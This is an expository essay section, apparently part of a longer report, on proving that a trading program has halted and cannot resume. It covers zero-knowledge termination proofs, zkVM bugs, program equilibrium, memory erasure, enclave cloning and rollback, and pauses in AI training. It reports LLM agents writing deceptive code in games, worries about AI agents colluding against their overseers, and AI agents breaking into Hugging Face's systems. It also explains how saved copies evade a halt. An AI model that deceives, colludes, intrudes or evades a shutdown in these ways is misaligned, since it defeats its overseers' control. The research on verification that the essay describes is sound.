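Other systems hide the proof itself instead of publishing a ranking function. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) handles the formulas that program verifiers commonly produce, which combine logic with arithmetic. The prover shows in zero knowledge that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Most formulas from a standard set of verification problems took a few seconds, and the slowest in the set took 39 seconds. The largest proof that fit in 128 GB of memory had 200,000 steps and took about three hours.

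ZKSMT reveals how many steps the proof has and how often it uses each rule. The version that Luick and colleagues tested does not support arrays or the bit-level arithmetic of real processors, so it cannot directly handle the integer overflow that can invalidate a termination proof. ZKSMT can hide the formula along with the proof, but then the clearing house also needs proof that the hidden formula describes the firm's program.

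The system in *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) first proves that a committed formula correctly translates a given source program, and then proves that the formula has the required property. It covers only bounded instances, so it would suit a promise that a computation will stop by a deadline better than a promise with no deadline. Ke and colleagues tested the two stages separately, so their figures do not show how long a complete proof would take.

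Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, in *zkPi*, do the same for proofs in Lean, which can express almost any mathematical argument, including the one about Goodstein sequences. Their system produced a zero-knowledge proof within four and a half minutes for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library. The theorem and certain definitions that the proof uses are public. Someone who had proved the Collatz conjecture could use zkPi to convince others without publishing the argument. Laufer and colleagues say that complex claims about the safety of programs will need more work.

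### Proving that one run halted

The firm might want to prove either of two claims:

- The program halts on every input.
- On this particular input, the program halted within T steps.

The ranking function supports the broader claim. A record of the run is enough to support the narrower one. A succinct proof of execution can replace that record, and the clearing house can check the proof in milliseconds even if the run took hours.

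The usual tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, explain how it works:

1. The zkVM runs the program and records every intermediate value in a table with one row per instruction.
2. A fixed set of equations states what each row must satisfy. For an addition, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs, as a 32-bit processor would compute it.
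3. The prover produces a short proof that the whole table satisfies all the equations.
4. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the table or running the program.

With such a proof, the firm could show that its program halted after 40,000 steps when given Tuesday's loss figures, signed by the exchange. But the firm can't produce the proof until the run is over, and the proof doesn't cover Wednesday's figures. It also doesn't show that the live program stopped, since the firm could have run a separate copy in the zkVM.

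A proof about a single run in a zkVM can still establish something about every run of the firm's secret program if the zkVM runs a proof checker. The firm gives the checker the program and a secret termination proof, then proves that the checker accepted. This needs no special cryptography for each kind of formula, but it can be very slow. When Luick and colleagues tried it with a general-purpose system on a six-step proof, it took an hour and 51 minutes, compared with two seconds for ZKSMT.

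The clearing house also needs the zkVM's equations to be complete. If one is missing, a dishonest firm can prove that a run happened when no processor could have carried it out. Wen and colleagues give an example from a zkVM called OpenVM. A 12-bit number in an instruction has a low part below 256 and a high part below 16. The number 4,095, which the processor reads as −1, is 255 + 15 × 256. OpenVM failed to check that the high part was below 16, so a prover could replace 15 with 31 and make the instruction use 8,191 instead of 4,095. A loop that should count down by one could then behave differently in the falsely proved run, and perhaps end when the real loop would not.

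Ordinary testing misses these errors because an honest run still gives the right result. Wen and colleagues built a tool, BEAK, that tampers with the recorded values where an equation is most likely to be missing and checks whether the zkVM still accepts them. In tests on six leading zkVMs, BEAK found 25 of 37 known bugs, while the best earlier tool found 5. It also found 14 previously unreported bugs, which the developers have since fixed. Some of the bugs make an honest proof impossible, but most of the known ones allow a false proof.

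BEAK missed a third of the known bugs, so undiscovered bugs probably remain. A bug found next year would also cast doubt on proofs the clearing house accepted this year, since a forged proof looks just like a real one. When a lot of money depends on a promise, the clearing house could ask for proofs from two zkVMs with different designs, because a cheat would then need a suitable bug in both.

### The limit in theory

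Laufer and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs exist, in theory, for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input. The halting problem is far outside this class.

In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues announced a theorem called MIP* = RE, in which a verifier with modest computing power questions two provers with unlimited power. The provers cannot communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles. By comparing their answers, the verifier can become convinced that a program halts on a given input, even if the run would take longer than the age of the universe. If the program never halts, the provers have almost no chance of convincing the verifier that it does.

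No trading firm has unlimited computing power, so the clearing house can't use this in practice. It also doesn't cover the whole promise, because RE is the class of claims that a finished computation can confirm when they are true, and "this program halts on every input" is not one of them.

### The committed program and the running one

A commitment does not show that the firm runs the committed program. In the explicit-state scheme, the firm could even commit to a polynomial that is zero everywhere, which describes a program that never takes a step. Such a program breaks no rule, so the proof would pass.

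Necula's recipient does not have this problem, because it runs the code it has just checked. The amanat's signature covers the executable, so the clearing house could compare the signed hash with the one the firm's hardware reports through attestation. The comparison is harder with zero-knowledge model checking, because the commitment is to a polynomial or a list of coefficients, while the hardware reports the hash of an executable. Somebody would have to prove that the commitment and the executable represent the same program. Berrang and colleagues list the security of the commitment before and after the proof as an open question.

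The exchange could avoid the comparison by accepting an order only if it comes with a proof of execution. The proof would show that the committed program produced the order from the exchange's latest signed data, and that the program's stop flag was still clear. The firm could run other programs, but the exchange would reject their orders. Because the firm would have to wait for a proof before every trade, this might work for a fund that trades once a day, but not for a firm that trades in milliseconds.

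## Programs that read each other's source before deciding to stop

Sometimes neither of two parties wants to stop unless the other does. Suppose that firms A and B both own a falling share and both run programs that keep selling it. If both programs stop, the price recovers. If only one stops, the other firm can sell at a better price while the first still holds its shares. The payoffs, say in millions of dollars, are:

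| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A firm gains 2 if the other's program stops and 1 if its own continues. Continuing is therefore better for each firm whatever the other does, but both gain more if both stop than if both continue. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with stopping as cooperation. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice, is for both to continue.

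The situation changes if each program can read the other's source code before it returns "stop" or "continue", but one-way reading isn't enough. If B's program can read A's but A's can't read B's, B's program can't affect what A's does, so B does best to continue. A can predict this and will continue too.

### Stopping only for an exact copy

One rule that works is "if the other program's text equals mine, stop; otherwise, continue". In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) trace this rule to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), and also find it in later work by Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no party can gain by submitting a different program.

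If both firms submit this program, the texts match, both programs stop, and each firm earns 2. If B submits anything else, A's program continues and B earns at most 1. The rule requires each program to know its own text. This is possible because one can write programs that reproduce their own source code, as Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

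The rule compares the programs' wording, not their behavior. If B's programmer adds a comma to a comment, the texts differ, both programs continue, and each firm earns 1. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs would also fail to cooperate if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. The firms could agree on a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to examine every text in advance.

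A program that only checks its opponent's source code for particular words is easy to fool. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs did this. He thinks the winner contained the words they searched for and defected anyway.

### Two programs that simulate each other

A program could instead run the other firm's program and copy its decision. This ignores commas and comments, but it fails if both firms do it:

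1. A's program runs B's program, with A's text as input.
2. To decide, B's program runs A's program, with B's text as input.
3. To decide, A's program runs B's program again, and so on forever.

Neither program ever returns an answer. To analyse such games, one has to either assume that every program halts or, as Oesterheld suggests, treat a program that never halts as choosing a default action, such as defecting. If the firms keep trading while their programs compute, "continue" is the natural default, and each firm earns 1.

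Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the rule by having the program stop outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the result. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Suppose that A submits this program with e = 0.1, and that B's program stops with probability p when it faces A's. A's program then stops with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. B gains 2 whenever A's program stops and 1 whenever its own continues, so on average it earns

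2(0.1 + 0.9p) + (1 − p) = 1.2 + 0.8p.

This average rises with p, so B's best reply is a program that always stops, which earns 2, compared with 1.2 for a program that always continues. For a general e, the average is 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p, so stopping is B's best reply as long as e is below one half.

If B submits the same program as A, each run has a 10% chance of stopping outright and a 90% chance of starting another simulation. The expected number of runs, counting the first, is 1/0.1 = 10. When a run stops outright, every earlier run copies that decision, so both programs stop with probability 1. The chain of runs has no maximum length, but the chance that it exceeds 100 runs is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

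With this repair, A's program stops a tenth of the time even against a program that always continues, so A earns 0.9 on average instead of 1. A smaller e would reduce this loss but lengthen the chain of simulations. With e = 0.01, the chain would average 100 runs.

With three firms, the method can fail. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each program simulates the other two with probability 1 − e, each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. For e = 0.1 this is 1.8, and the simulations can multiply without limit. Let q be the probability that a run eventually finishes. A run finishes if it stops without simulating or if both of its simulations finish, so q = 0.1 + 0.9q². The correct solution is the smaller one, q = 1/9, so the program has an 8/9 chance of never deciding.

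### Stopping when there is a proof

A program can also reason about the other program without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the rule "stop if I can prove that the other program stops; otherwise, continue". If the proof system proves only true statements, a program with this rule stops only if the other program also stops.

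When two such programs read each other's source, both stop. This result is less obvious, because each program's stopping seems to depend on the other stopping first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to continue. Critch says that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them, like him, got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem. Let P be a statement in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. This is surprising because the condition sounds harmless. One might expect a system to prove it for every P, but then it would prove every statement, including the false ones. The proof of Löb's theorem goes roughly as follows:

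1. Logicians can construct a statement Q that is equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose Q is provable. Then the system proves "if Q is provable, then P is true". It also proves that Q is provable, since it can check the proof of Q. Combining these gives a proof of P. So if Q is provable, P is provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if Q is provable, P is true.
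4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to Q, so we have now proved Q. Since Q is provable, step 3 gives us P.

For the two trading programs, let P be "both programs stop". If P has a proof, so does the statement that B's program stops, so A's program finds the proof it is looking for and stops. B's program stops for the same reason. Thus if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this conditional from the source code alone, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. Each program finds the proof, and both stop.

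This argument works even if the two programs' source texts differ. Barasz and colleagues note that the programs can be written in different languages and use different proof systems, within certain limits.

### Which statement to prove

The rule must look for a proof that the other program stops. If two firms instead use the more generous-sounding rule "continue if I can prove that the other program continues; otherwise, stop", both programs continue, by the same argument from Löb's theorem.

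The more generous rule does even worse against the original one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this case, previously an open problem, by a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If we swap "stop" and "continue" throughout one program, we get the other. In their proof system, the same swap turns any proof that one program searches for into an equally long proof that the other searches for, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail.

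The two proof searches cannot both succeed. If they did, the program with the original rule would stop because it had proved that the other stops, but the other would continue. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. The program with the original rule continues and earns 3, and the one with the generous rule stops and earns 0.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that searches through all possible proofs never halts if there is no proof to find, as would happen against a program that always continues. Barasz and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by working with logical formulas instead of running programs.

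Critch proved a version of the result for programs that halt. Each program checks only proofs of up to k characters and continues if it finds none. He showed that a form of Löb's theorem still holds for such searches, so two of these programs both stop when their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

Such a program always halts in theory, but it may take impossibly long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 characters. Duclaux and colleagues say that completing such searches is computationally impractical. They worked out the results of their games by proving how the programs would behave instead of running them, and they checked these proofs in Lean.

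A limit on proof length can also leave the result unknown. Suppose B's program searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that A's program has a particular text. B's program continues if it finds such a proof and stops if it doesn't. A's program has a different text, so B's search fails and B's program stops. But A's program stops only if it finds a proof, also within k characters, that B's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search fails may take more characters than the search allowed, and whether a short enough proof exists here depends on an open problem in logic. Firms that want a predictable result should therefore make stopping depend on finding a proof rather than on failing to find one.

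### Language models that write the programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs. Each model was shown 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88.0% of the programs with their class names hidden, and for 84.2% with nearly all names scrambled. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices, which is a drawback for Oesterheld's repair.

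The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play a ten-round game against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. Afterwards, the agents saw the code and the results, and wrote new programs. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, told others to do so without deception, and allowed a third group to deceive where it helped.

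Only the deceptive agents often wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead the other side, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which the more successful agents multiplied, the results depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the agents with no instructions about deception took over.

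These games provide fairly little evidence about a single decision to stop. In a repeated game, a program can cooperate by responding to its opponent's earlier moves, without reading any code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The models are also old, and newer ones may well read code better.

### What the theory takes for granted

The theory assumes that the source code each party reads is the code that runs. Suppose A shows B a program that stops, but A actually runs a different program that continues. B's program may correctly prove that the disclosed program stops and then stop itself, leaving A with 3 and B with 0.

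Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each party can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other party. They prove that any equilibrium in which both parties choose their programs without randomizing then leads to an equilibrium of the original game. A and B therefore both continue, however carefully they read each other's source. The firms need a way to ensure that the source they read matches the program that runs, such as attestation or Freeman's proposal to build a successor under joint supervision.

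The code also has to stay fixed between the reading and the decision. If A can edit its program after B's program has read it, B might as well have been shown the wrong text. An exchange could prevent this by collecting both programs before a deadline and running them itself. It would then carry out the programs' decisions by cancelling the trading permission of each firm whose program returns "stop".

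Finally, the programs need enough computing power to analyse each other. No program can correctly predict every other program, since that would solve the halting problem, so each will fail to recognise some opponents that would have stopped. Oesterheld doubts that one can prove things about many programs in practice. Simulation works even on a program that nobody understands, such as a large neural network, but the simulating firm must be able to run it several times before the deadline.

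Firms may not need full disclosure. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight fixed programs that received partial information about their opponents, measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they faced a suitable opponent, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. Requiring only 50% confidence lowered the threshold to 0.14, and requiring complete certainty raised it to 1. These thresholds depend on an assumption about the open problem of failed searches, and under the opposite assumption there was no single threshold.

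Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents cooperating against the people who oversee them. A clearing house might have a similar worry, because two firms whose programs can reliably coordinate a halt could also coordinate something the clearing house has forbidden.

### What disclosure can cost

A program that stops whatever happens is easy to exploit once other programs can read its source. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called PrudentBot, which stops only if it can prove that the other program stops when facing PrudentBot and continues when facing a program that always continues. PrudentBot stops when it meets a copy of itself, but exploits a program that stops unconditionally by continuing.

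The table shows what a firm earns on average with each rule, if e is 0.1 and the proof searches are long enough.

| Firm's rule | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an extra comma | Against "always continue" | Against "always stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the texts match | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Oesterheld's repair | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Stop on a proof that the other stops | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
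| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A firm can also use disclosure to make an unfair demand. Suppose A publishes a fixed program before B has written one. The program stops 51% of the time if B's program always stops, and otherwise it always continues. B earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average if its program always stops and 1 if it does not, so it does slightly better by giving in. A then earns 2 + 0.49 = 2.49 on average. B could try to avoid this by publishing a similar demand first, but if both firms publish such demands at once, both programs continue.

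The source may also reveal information unrelated to the decision to stop. Oesterheld suggests that trading firms usually hide their programs because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. If A's code shows that A will sell all its shares when the price falls to $90, B could try to push the price that low and buy them cheaply. Even a promise that saves both firms money might not be worth that risk.

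*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies this problem with an example about two countries on the verge of war. The first country doesn't know whether the second country's army is strong or weak. It offers to divide a disputed territory, but the offer is so low that only a weak country would accept it. If the second country is strong, it refuses, and they fight a destructive war.

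The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack there. A strong country therefore prefers to keep the inspectors out and risk war.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, the second country reveals everything only if the first has committed to make an acceptable offer and not to attack the weak point. The first country must be committed before it learns the secret, because afterwards it would prefer to attack.

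The second country would not need this condition if it could show its strength without showing its weak point. A strong country would then reveal its strength, so the first country could infer that a country that refused was weak. Similarly, firm A could put the code that decides when to stop in a separate module and disclose only that module, as long as the rest of the program can't override it. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a neural network may have no cleanly separated parts, so revealing anything about it could mean revealing everything.

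They also show how programs could make the conditional exchange by simulating each other. As in Oesterheld's repair, each program has a small chance of cooperating outright. To stop the simulations from multiplying when there are more than two parties, the programs share random numbers, so that all the programs at the same depth of simulation cooperate outright together. The programs must not be able to tell how deep they are, or one could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real decision, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests.

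A program that discloses its source may expose its secrets to the other party before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only their decisions and whatever information the agents agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Trading firms could do the same with copies of their programs, but they would first have to agree on who builds the box and how to inspect it, as with the sealed server that Chaki and colleagues proposed.

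## Showing that a process has ended and cannot resume

Suppose the firm's losses pass the limit and the firm reports that its trading program has halted. The clearing house now has to check that the process (the running program together with its data in the machine's memory) has ended and that nobody can resume it.

### Silence, logs and saved copies

Silence shows very little, because a program can stop sending orders and keep running. A log entry that reads "halted at 12:10" is weak evidence, because the firm could have written it at any time. A signed final message can't show that its sender has ended, because the sender had to be running to send it.

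A process that has really stopped may still be resumed later, because operators of long computations routinely save their progress in case of a fault. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) cites a training run of the language model Llama 3.1 that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Its tool saves everything a process holds in main memory and on its graphics processors, and later restores it, without any change to the program. *PhoenixOS* (2024) describes a system that can save a process while it keeps running, so an observer might not notice a pause. *CRIU* (2024) reports that a saved test program could also resume on another computer with the same type of processor.

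The firm could therefore save the trading program at 12:00, halt it in front of witnesses at 12:10, and resume the saved copy next week with its stop flag still clear.

### Filling the whole memory

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a way in 2010 to show that nothing of an old program remains on a small device. The verifier does not search for the old program but sends enough random data to overwrite it:

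1. The verifier sends n random bits, where n is the size of the device's whole writable memory.
2. The device stores them, overwriting everything else.
3. The device sends all n bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns enough of it to fill its writable memory had no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines the goal as having the device's whole writable memory equal the verifier's data at some step of the protocol.

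The device can reduce traffic by returning a short value computed from the data. An ordinary hash is unsafe for this, because the device could compute it as the data arrived, discard each piece, and keep the old program. Perito and Tsudik instead use a message authentication code, which depends on a key as well as on the data, and take the last 128 or more random bits as the key. The device can't start the computation until the key arrives, so it has to store everything that came before. The routine that does this is in read-only memory, which software can't alter.

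In a test on a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, receiving the random data took about 59 seconds at 11,000 bytes per second, and computing the code took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on its type.

### The numbers for a 64 MiB device

A device with 64 MiB of memory holds 536,870,912 bits. Sending that much random data would take an hour and 42 minutes at the sensor's speed, but only 5.4 seconds over a connection of 100 million bits per second.

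If the device secretly keeps y bits of the old program, it has only n − y bits left for the random data, so this part of its memory can be in at most 2^(n−y) states. Each state leads to one reply, but there are 2^n possible random strings, and each requires a different reply. The device can therefore reply correctly to at most 2^(n−y) of the strings, so its chance of success is at most 2^(−y). This limit is 1 in 256 if it keeps one byte and about 1 in 10^2,466 if it keeps 1 KiB. When the reply is a 128-bit code, the device could instead guess the code, with about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being right.

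Perito and Tsudik also consider computing the code over a random sample of the memory. In their example, the device checks 512 of 5,120 blocks, and 51 blocks contain old material. The chance of missing all 51 is about (1 − 51/5,120)^512, or 0.6%. (The paper prints 0.06%, apparently by mistake.)

### Known memory and no outside help

The proof fails if the device has writable memory that the verifier doesn't know about. A device listed as 64 MiB could keep the old program on an extra 1 MiB chip and pass every time. Flash storage makes this hard to rule out. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to confirm a deletion is to read every physical block, which takes too much time and money to recommend.

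Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and note that no software method can work in general without this assumption. This assumption suits an owner who wants to remove malware from a sensor. But the trading firm owns the server and could add a chip, so the clearing house would have to supply the machine or inspect it thoroughly.

The device must also have no outside help during the protocol. Otherwise, a second computer could store the random data and compute the reply while the old program stayed in the device's memory. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to prevent this.

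### Sending less data

Later protocols send less data than the memory holds. In one that Stefan Dziembowski and two colleagues published in 2011, the verifier sends a short random seed. The device uses it to compute a long series of values, each a hash of its position in the series and certain earlier values, and fills its memory with them. The verifier then asks for a few values and expects quick answers. A device that has discarded values to make room must recompute them, which takes too long.

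The work grows with the square of the memory size. Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias reduced it in 2014, but their proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, timed these and other protocols on small devices:

| Protocol | Data sent to the device | Share of memory erased | 8 KB on a faster chip | 2 KB on a slower chip |
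|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | As much as the memory | All | 23.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | Short seed | All | 1.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Short seed | 1/32 | 1.3 s | 16.7 s |

Dziembowski's protocol does well here because the memories are tiny. On the faster chip, filling the memory took about 1.7 of the protocol's 1.9 seconds. If that time grew with the square of the memory size, the same chip would need about three and a half years to fill 64 MiB.

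Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent data destruction. The protocols clear a device for new software, but they are not designed to stop a laboratory from recovering traces of the old contents.

### Timing instead of isolation

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) allows the device to communicate with a distant helper. In its simplest protocol, the verifier fills the device's memory with random data, then repeatedly asks for a randomly chosen block. The device must answer before the helper could supply the block.

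No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A one-millisecond limit therefore rules out helpers more than 150 kilometres away. To rule out a server ten metres away, the limit would have to be about 67 billionths of a second, and the clearing house would still have to search the building.

Checking random blocks also gives a weaker guarantee than a reply computed from the whole memory. Suppose the verifier divides the 64 MiB into 2,097,152 blocks of 32 bytes and asks for 71 of them, the number of requests that Gil-Pons and colleagues used in their tests. The theorem by Bursuc and colleagues gives the upper limits in the last two rows:

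| Old material kept | Chance of passing 71 checks |
|---|---|
| 1 KiB | At least 99.9% |
| 1 MiB | At most 43% |
| 10% of the memory | At most 0.08% |

About 590 checks would reduce the limit for 1 MiB to one in a thousand. But a small program that later downloads the rest of the old program may fit in 1 KiB, and these checks would almost certainly miss it.

### Destroying the only key

If the firm encrypts every saved state with a 256-bit key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. This works only if the cipher is sound and, above all, no other copy of the key exists. The firm can't prove that it never copied the key, which is short enough to write on a scrap of paper.

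The clearing house can avoid relying on the firm's word by holding part of the key. It chooses a random number A, the trading machine chooses a random number B, and they combine them so that neither alone reveals anything about the key. Whenever the program restarts from a saved state, it has to get A from the clearing house. Once the program has halted, the clearing house destroys A itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else to do so.

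However, the whole key and the unencrypted program are in memory while the program runs. If the firm can read that memory, it can copy both. The program must therefore run in a trusted execution environment.

### Restarts inside protected hardware

A program running in such an environment, often called an enclave, can still resume after it stops. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examines Intel's SGX, which encrypts an enclave's saved data with a key specific to the machine. Other machines can't read that data, but two attacks remain possible on the original machine.

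The first is a rollback, for which *The Forking Way* (2024) gives a short example. The operator ends the enclave and restarts it with an older saved state. If the trading program saved "flag clear" at 12:00 and "halted" at 12:10, the firm could restart it with the 12:00 file, and the program would start trading again. A hardware counter that can only go up prevents this if the program records the count in each file and rejects files with an old count.

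The second attack is cloning, in which the operator starts the same program twice on one machine. SGX can't distinguish between the two enclaves, and both can read the same saved files. One can halt while the other keeps trading. Briongos and colleagues found that 14 of 72 SGX applications were vulnerable to cloning, including three that used counters that protected them against rollback.

The design in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) refuses to start a program if an identical one is already active. For existing SGX machines, Briongos and colleagues earlier built CloneBuster, which detects a clone by the way it displaces data in the processor's cache. A trusted outsider can also track the latest state. The clearing house could do this by giving out A only once for each saved state, and only for the newest one.

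### Agents that forget what they read

Deletion inside an enclave can also protect a secret that somebody had to read. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, consider an inventor who can't sell an idea without revealing it, and an investor who could then use it without paying. Each sends an AI agent into an enclave:

1. The investor's agent receives a spending limit, and the inventor's agent receives the idea.
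2. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either agent withdraws, the enclave deletes the session and shuts down.

A clearing house could use such an agent in place of the sealed server that Chaki and colleagues proposed for checking secret source code.

Nobody watches the deletion. The evidence is an attestation that the enclave runs a program that deletes the session, together with the assumption that nothing leaked out earlier. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real enclaves are imperfect. They propose splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. If each breach has a probability p of detection, and each colluding provider then pays a penalty C, the scheme can protect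 a secret worth up to

Φ = k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With three providers and a penalty of $10 million, Φ is $210 million if the chance of detection, p, is 50%, but only about $11 million if p is 10%. The protection depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate because undetected breaches leave no record.

### Certified deletion

Ordinary data can be copied without leaving a trace, but no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this fact in 2020 to design a form of encryption whose recipient can prove that it has deleted a message. In simplified form:

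1. The sender encodes random bits in single particles of light, using one of two methods for each particle and keeping the choice secret. Reading a particle by the wrong method gives a random result and destroys the bit.
2. The bits encoded by the first method hide the message. The others serve as checks.
3. To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle by the second method and reports the results.
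4. The sender compares the results for the check bits with the originals.

If the recipient had read every particle by the first method to save the message, it would have to guess the check bits. With 100 check bits, its chance of guessing them all correctly would be about 1 in 10^30. After a valid deletion, the message stays unreadable even if the recipient later learns the sender's secret choices and has unlimited computing power.

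The certificate covers only this encrypted message. If the recipient had the key before the deletion, it could have decrypted the message and kept an ordinary copy. The method also can't certify that the trading program was deleted, since the program is stored as ordinary data on the firm's server.

### Programs that run only once

A one-time program lets its recipient choose one input, get the result, and learn nothing else about the program. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008. Software alone can't achieve this, because the recipient could copy the program and run each copy on a different input.

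*New Quantum Internet Applications via Verifiable One-Time Programs* (Stambler, 2025) describes the usual way to build a one-time program. The maker scrambles the program so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input. For each bit, a special memory holds two keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and reading either key destroys the other. The recipient can copy the scrambled program but can read the keys for only one input.

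The memory can be tamper-proof hardware or a set of quantum states, the latter together with an assumption such as a limit on how much quantum data the recipient can store. These states usually decay quickly, and Stambler mentions programs that exist for only milliseconds.

His own contribution lets the recipient check such a program before using it. Suppose the maker splits each of the two keys for an input bit into 80 shares, any 41 of which are enough to recover that key. Each of 80 small one-time programs gives out a share of either key, but not both. The recipient uses ten programs to test shares of the first key and ten to test shares of the second. It can use the remaining 60 to recover the key it wants. It can't recover both keys, because that would take 82 shares and the programs give out only 80.

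The trading firm could receive 500 one-time programs, each able to process one batch of orders. Saving and restoring the machine would not let the firm reuse a program, because the keys for any other input would be gone. But whoever made the programs could make more, so someone other than the firm would have to make them.

### Copies elsewhere

Suppose the firm copied its trading program to a second server last month. The copy plays no part when the first server erases its memory or attests that it has deleted its data. The clearing house therefore receives the same messages whether or not the copy exists, and cannot detect it through any protocol with the first server alone.

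All these methods prove something about a particular device or secret. To rule out a usable copy elsewhere, the clearing house needs one of three further facts:

- **Isolation:** the program has had no way to leave the machine since its installation.
- **A unique key:** any copy is useless without a key that no longer exists or that somebody else controls.
- **Physics:** the secret is in a quantum state that nobody can copy.

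Physics does not help with an ordinary trading program. If the exchange accepts only orders signed with one registered key, cancelling that key stops any hidden copy from trading there. If the computation itself is the danger, the clearing house needs the program to be isolated or to depend on a decryption key that the firm has never been able to copy.

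## Checking a pause in AI training

People who want to pause AI training are worried about the computation itself. Training adjusts a model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, to make the model more capable, and a developer can do this in a data centre with no connection to the outside world. An exchange can make a runaway trading program harmless by refusing its orders, but a training run can continue without sending out anything that others could refuse.

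### What OpenAI and Anthropic said they had stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

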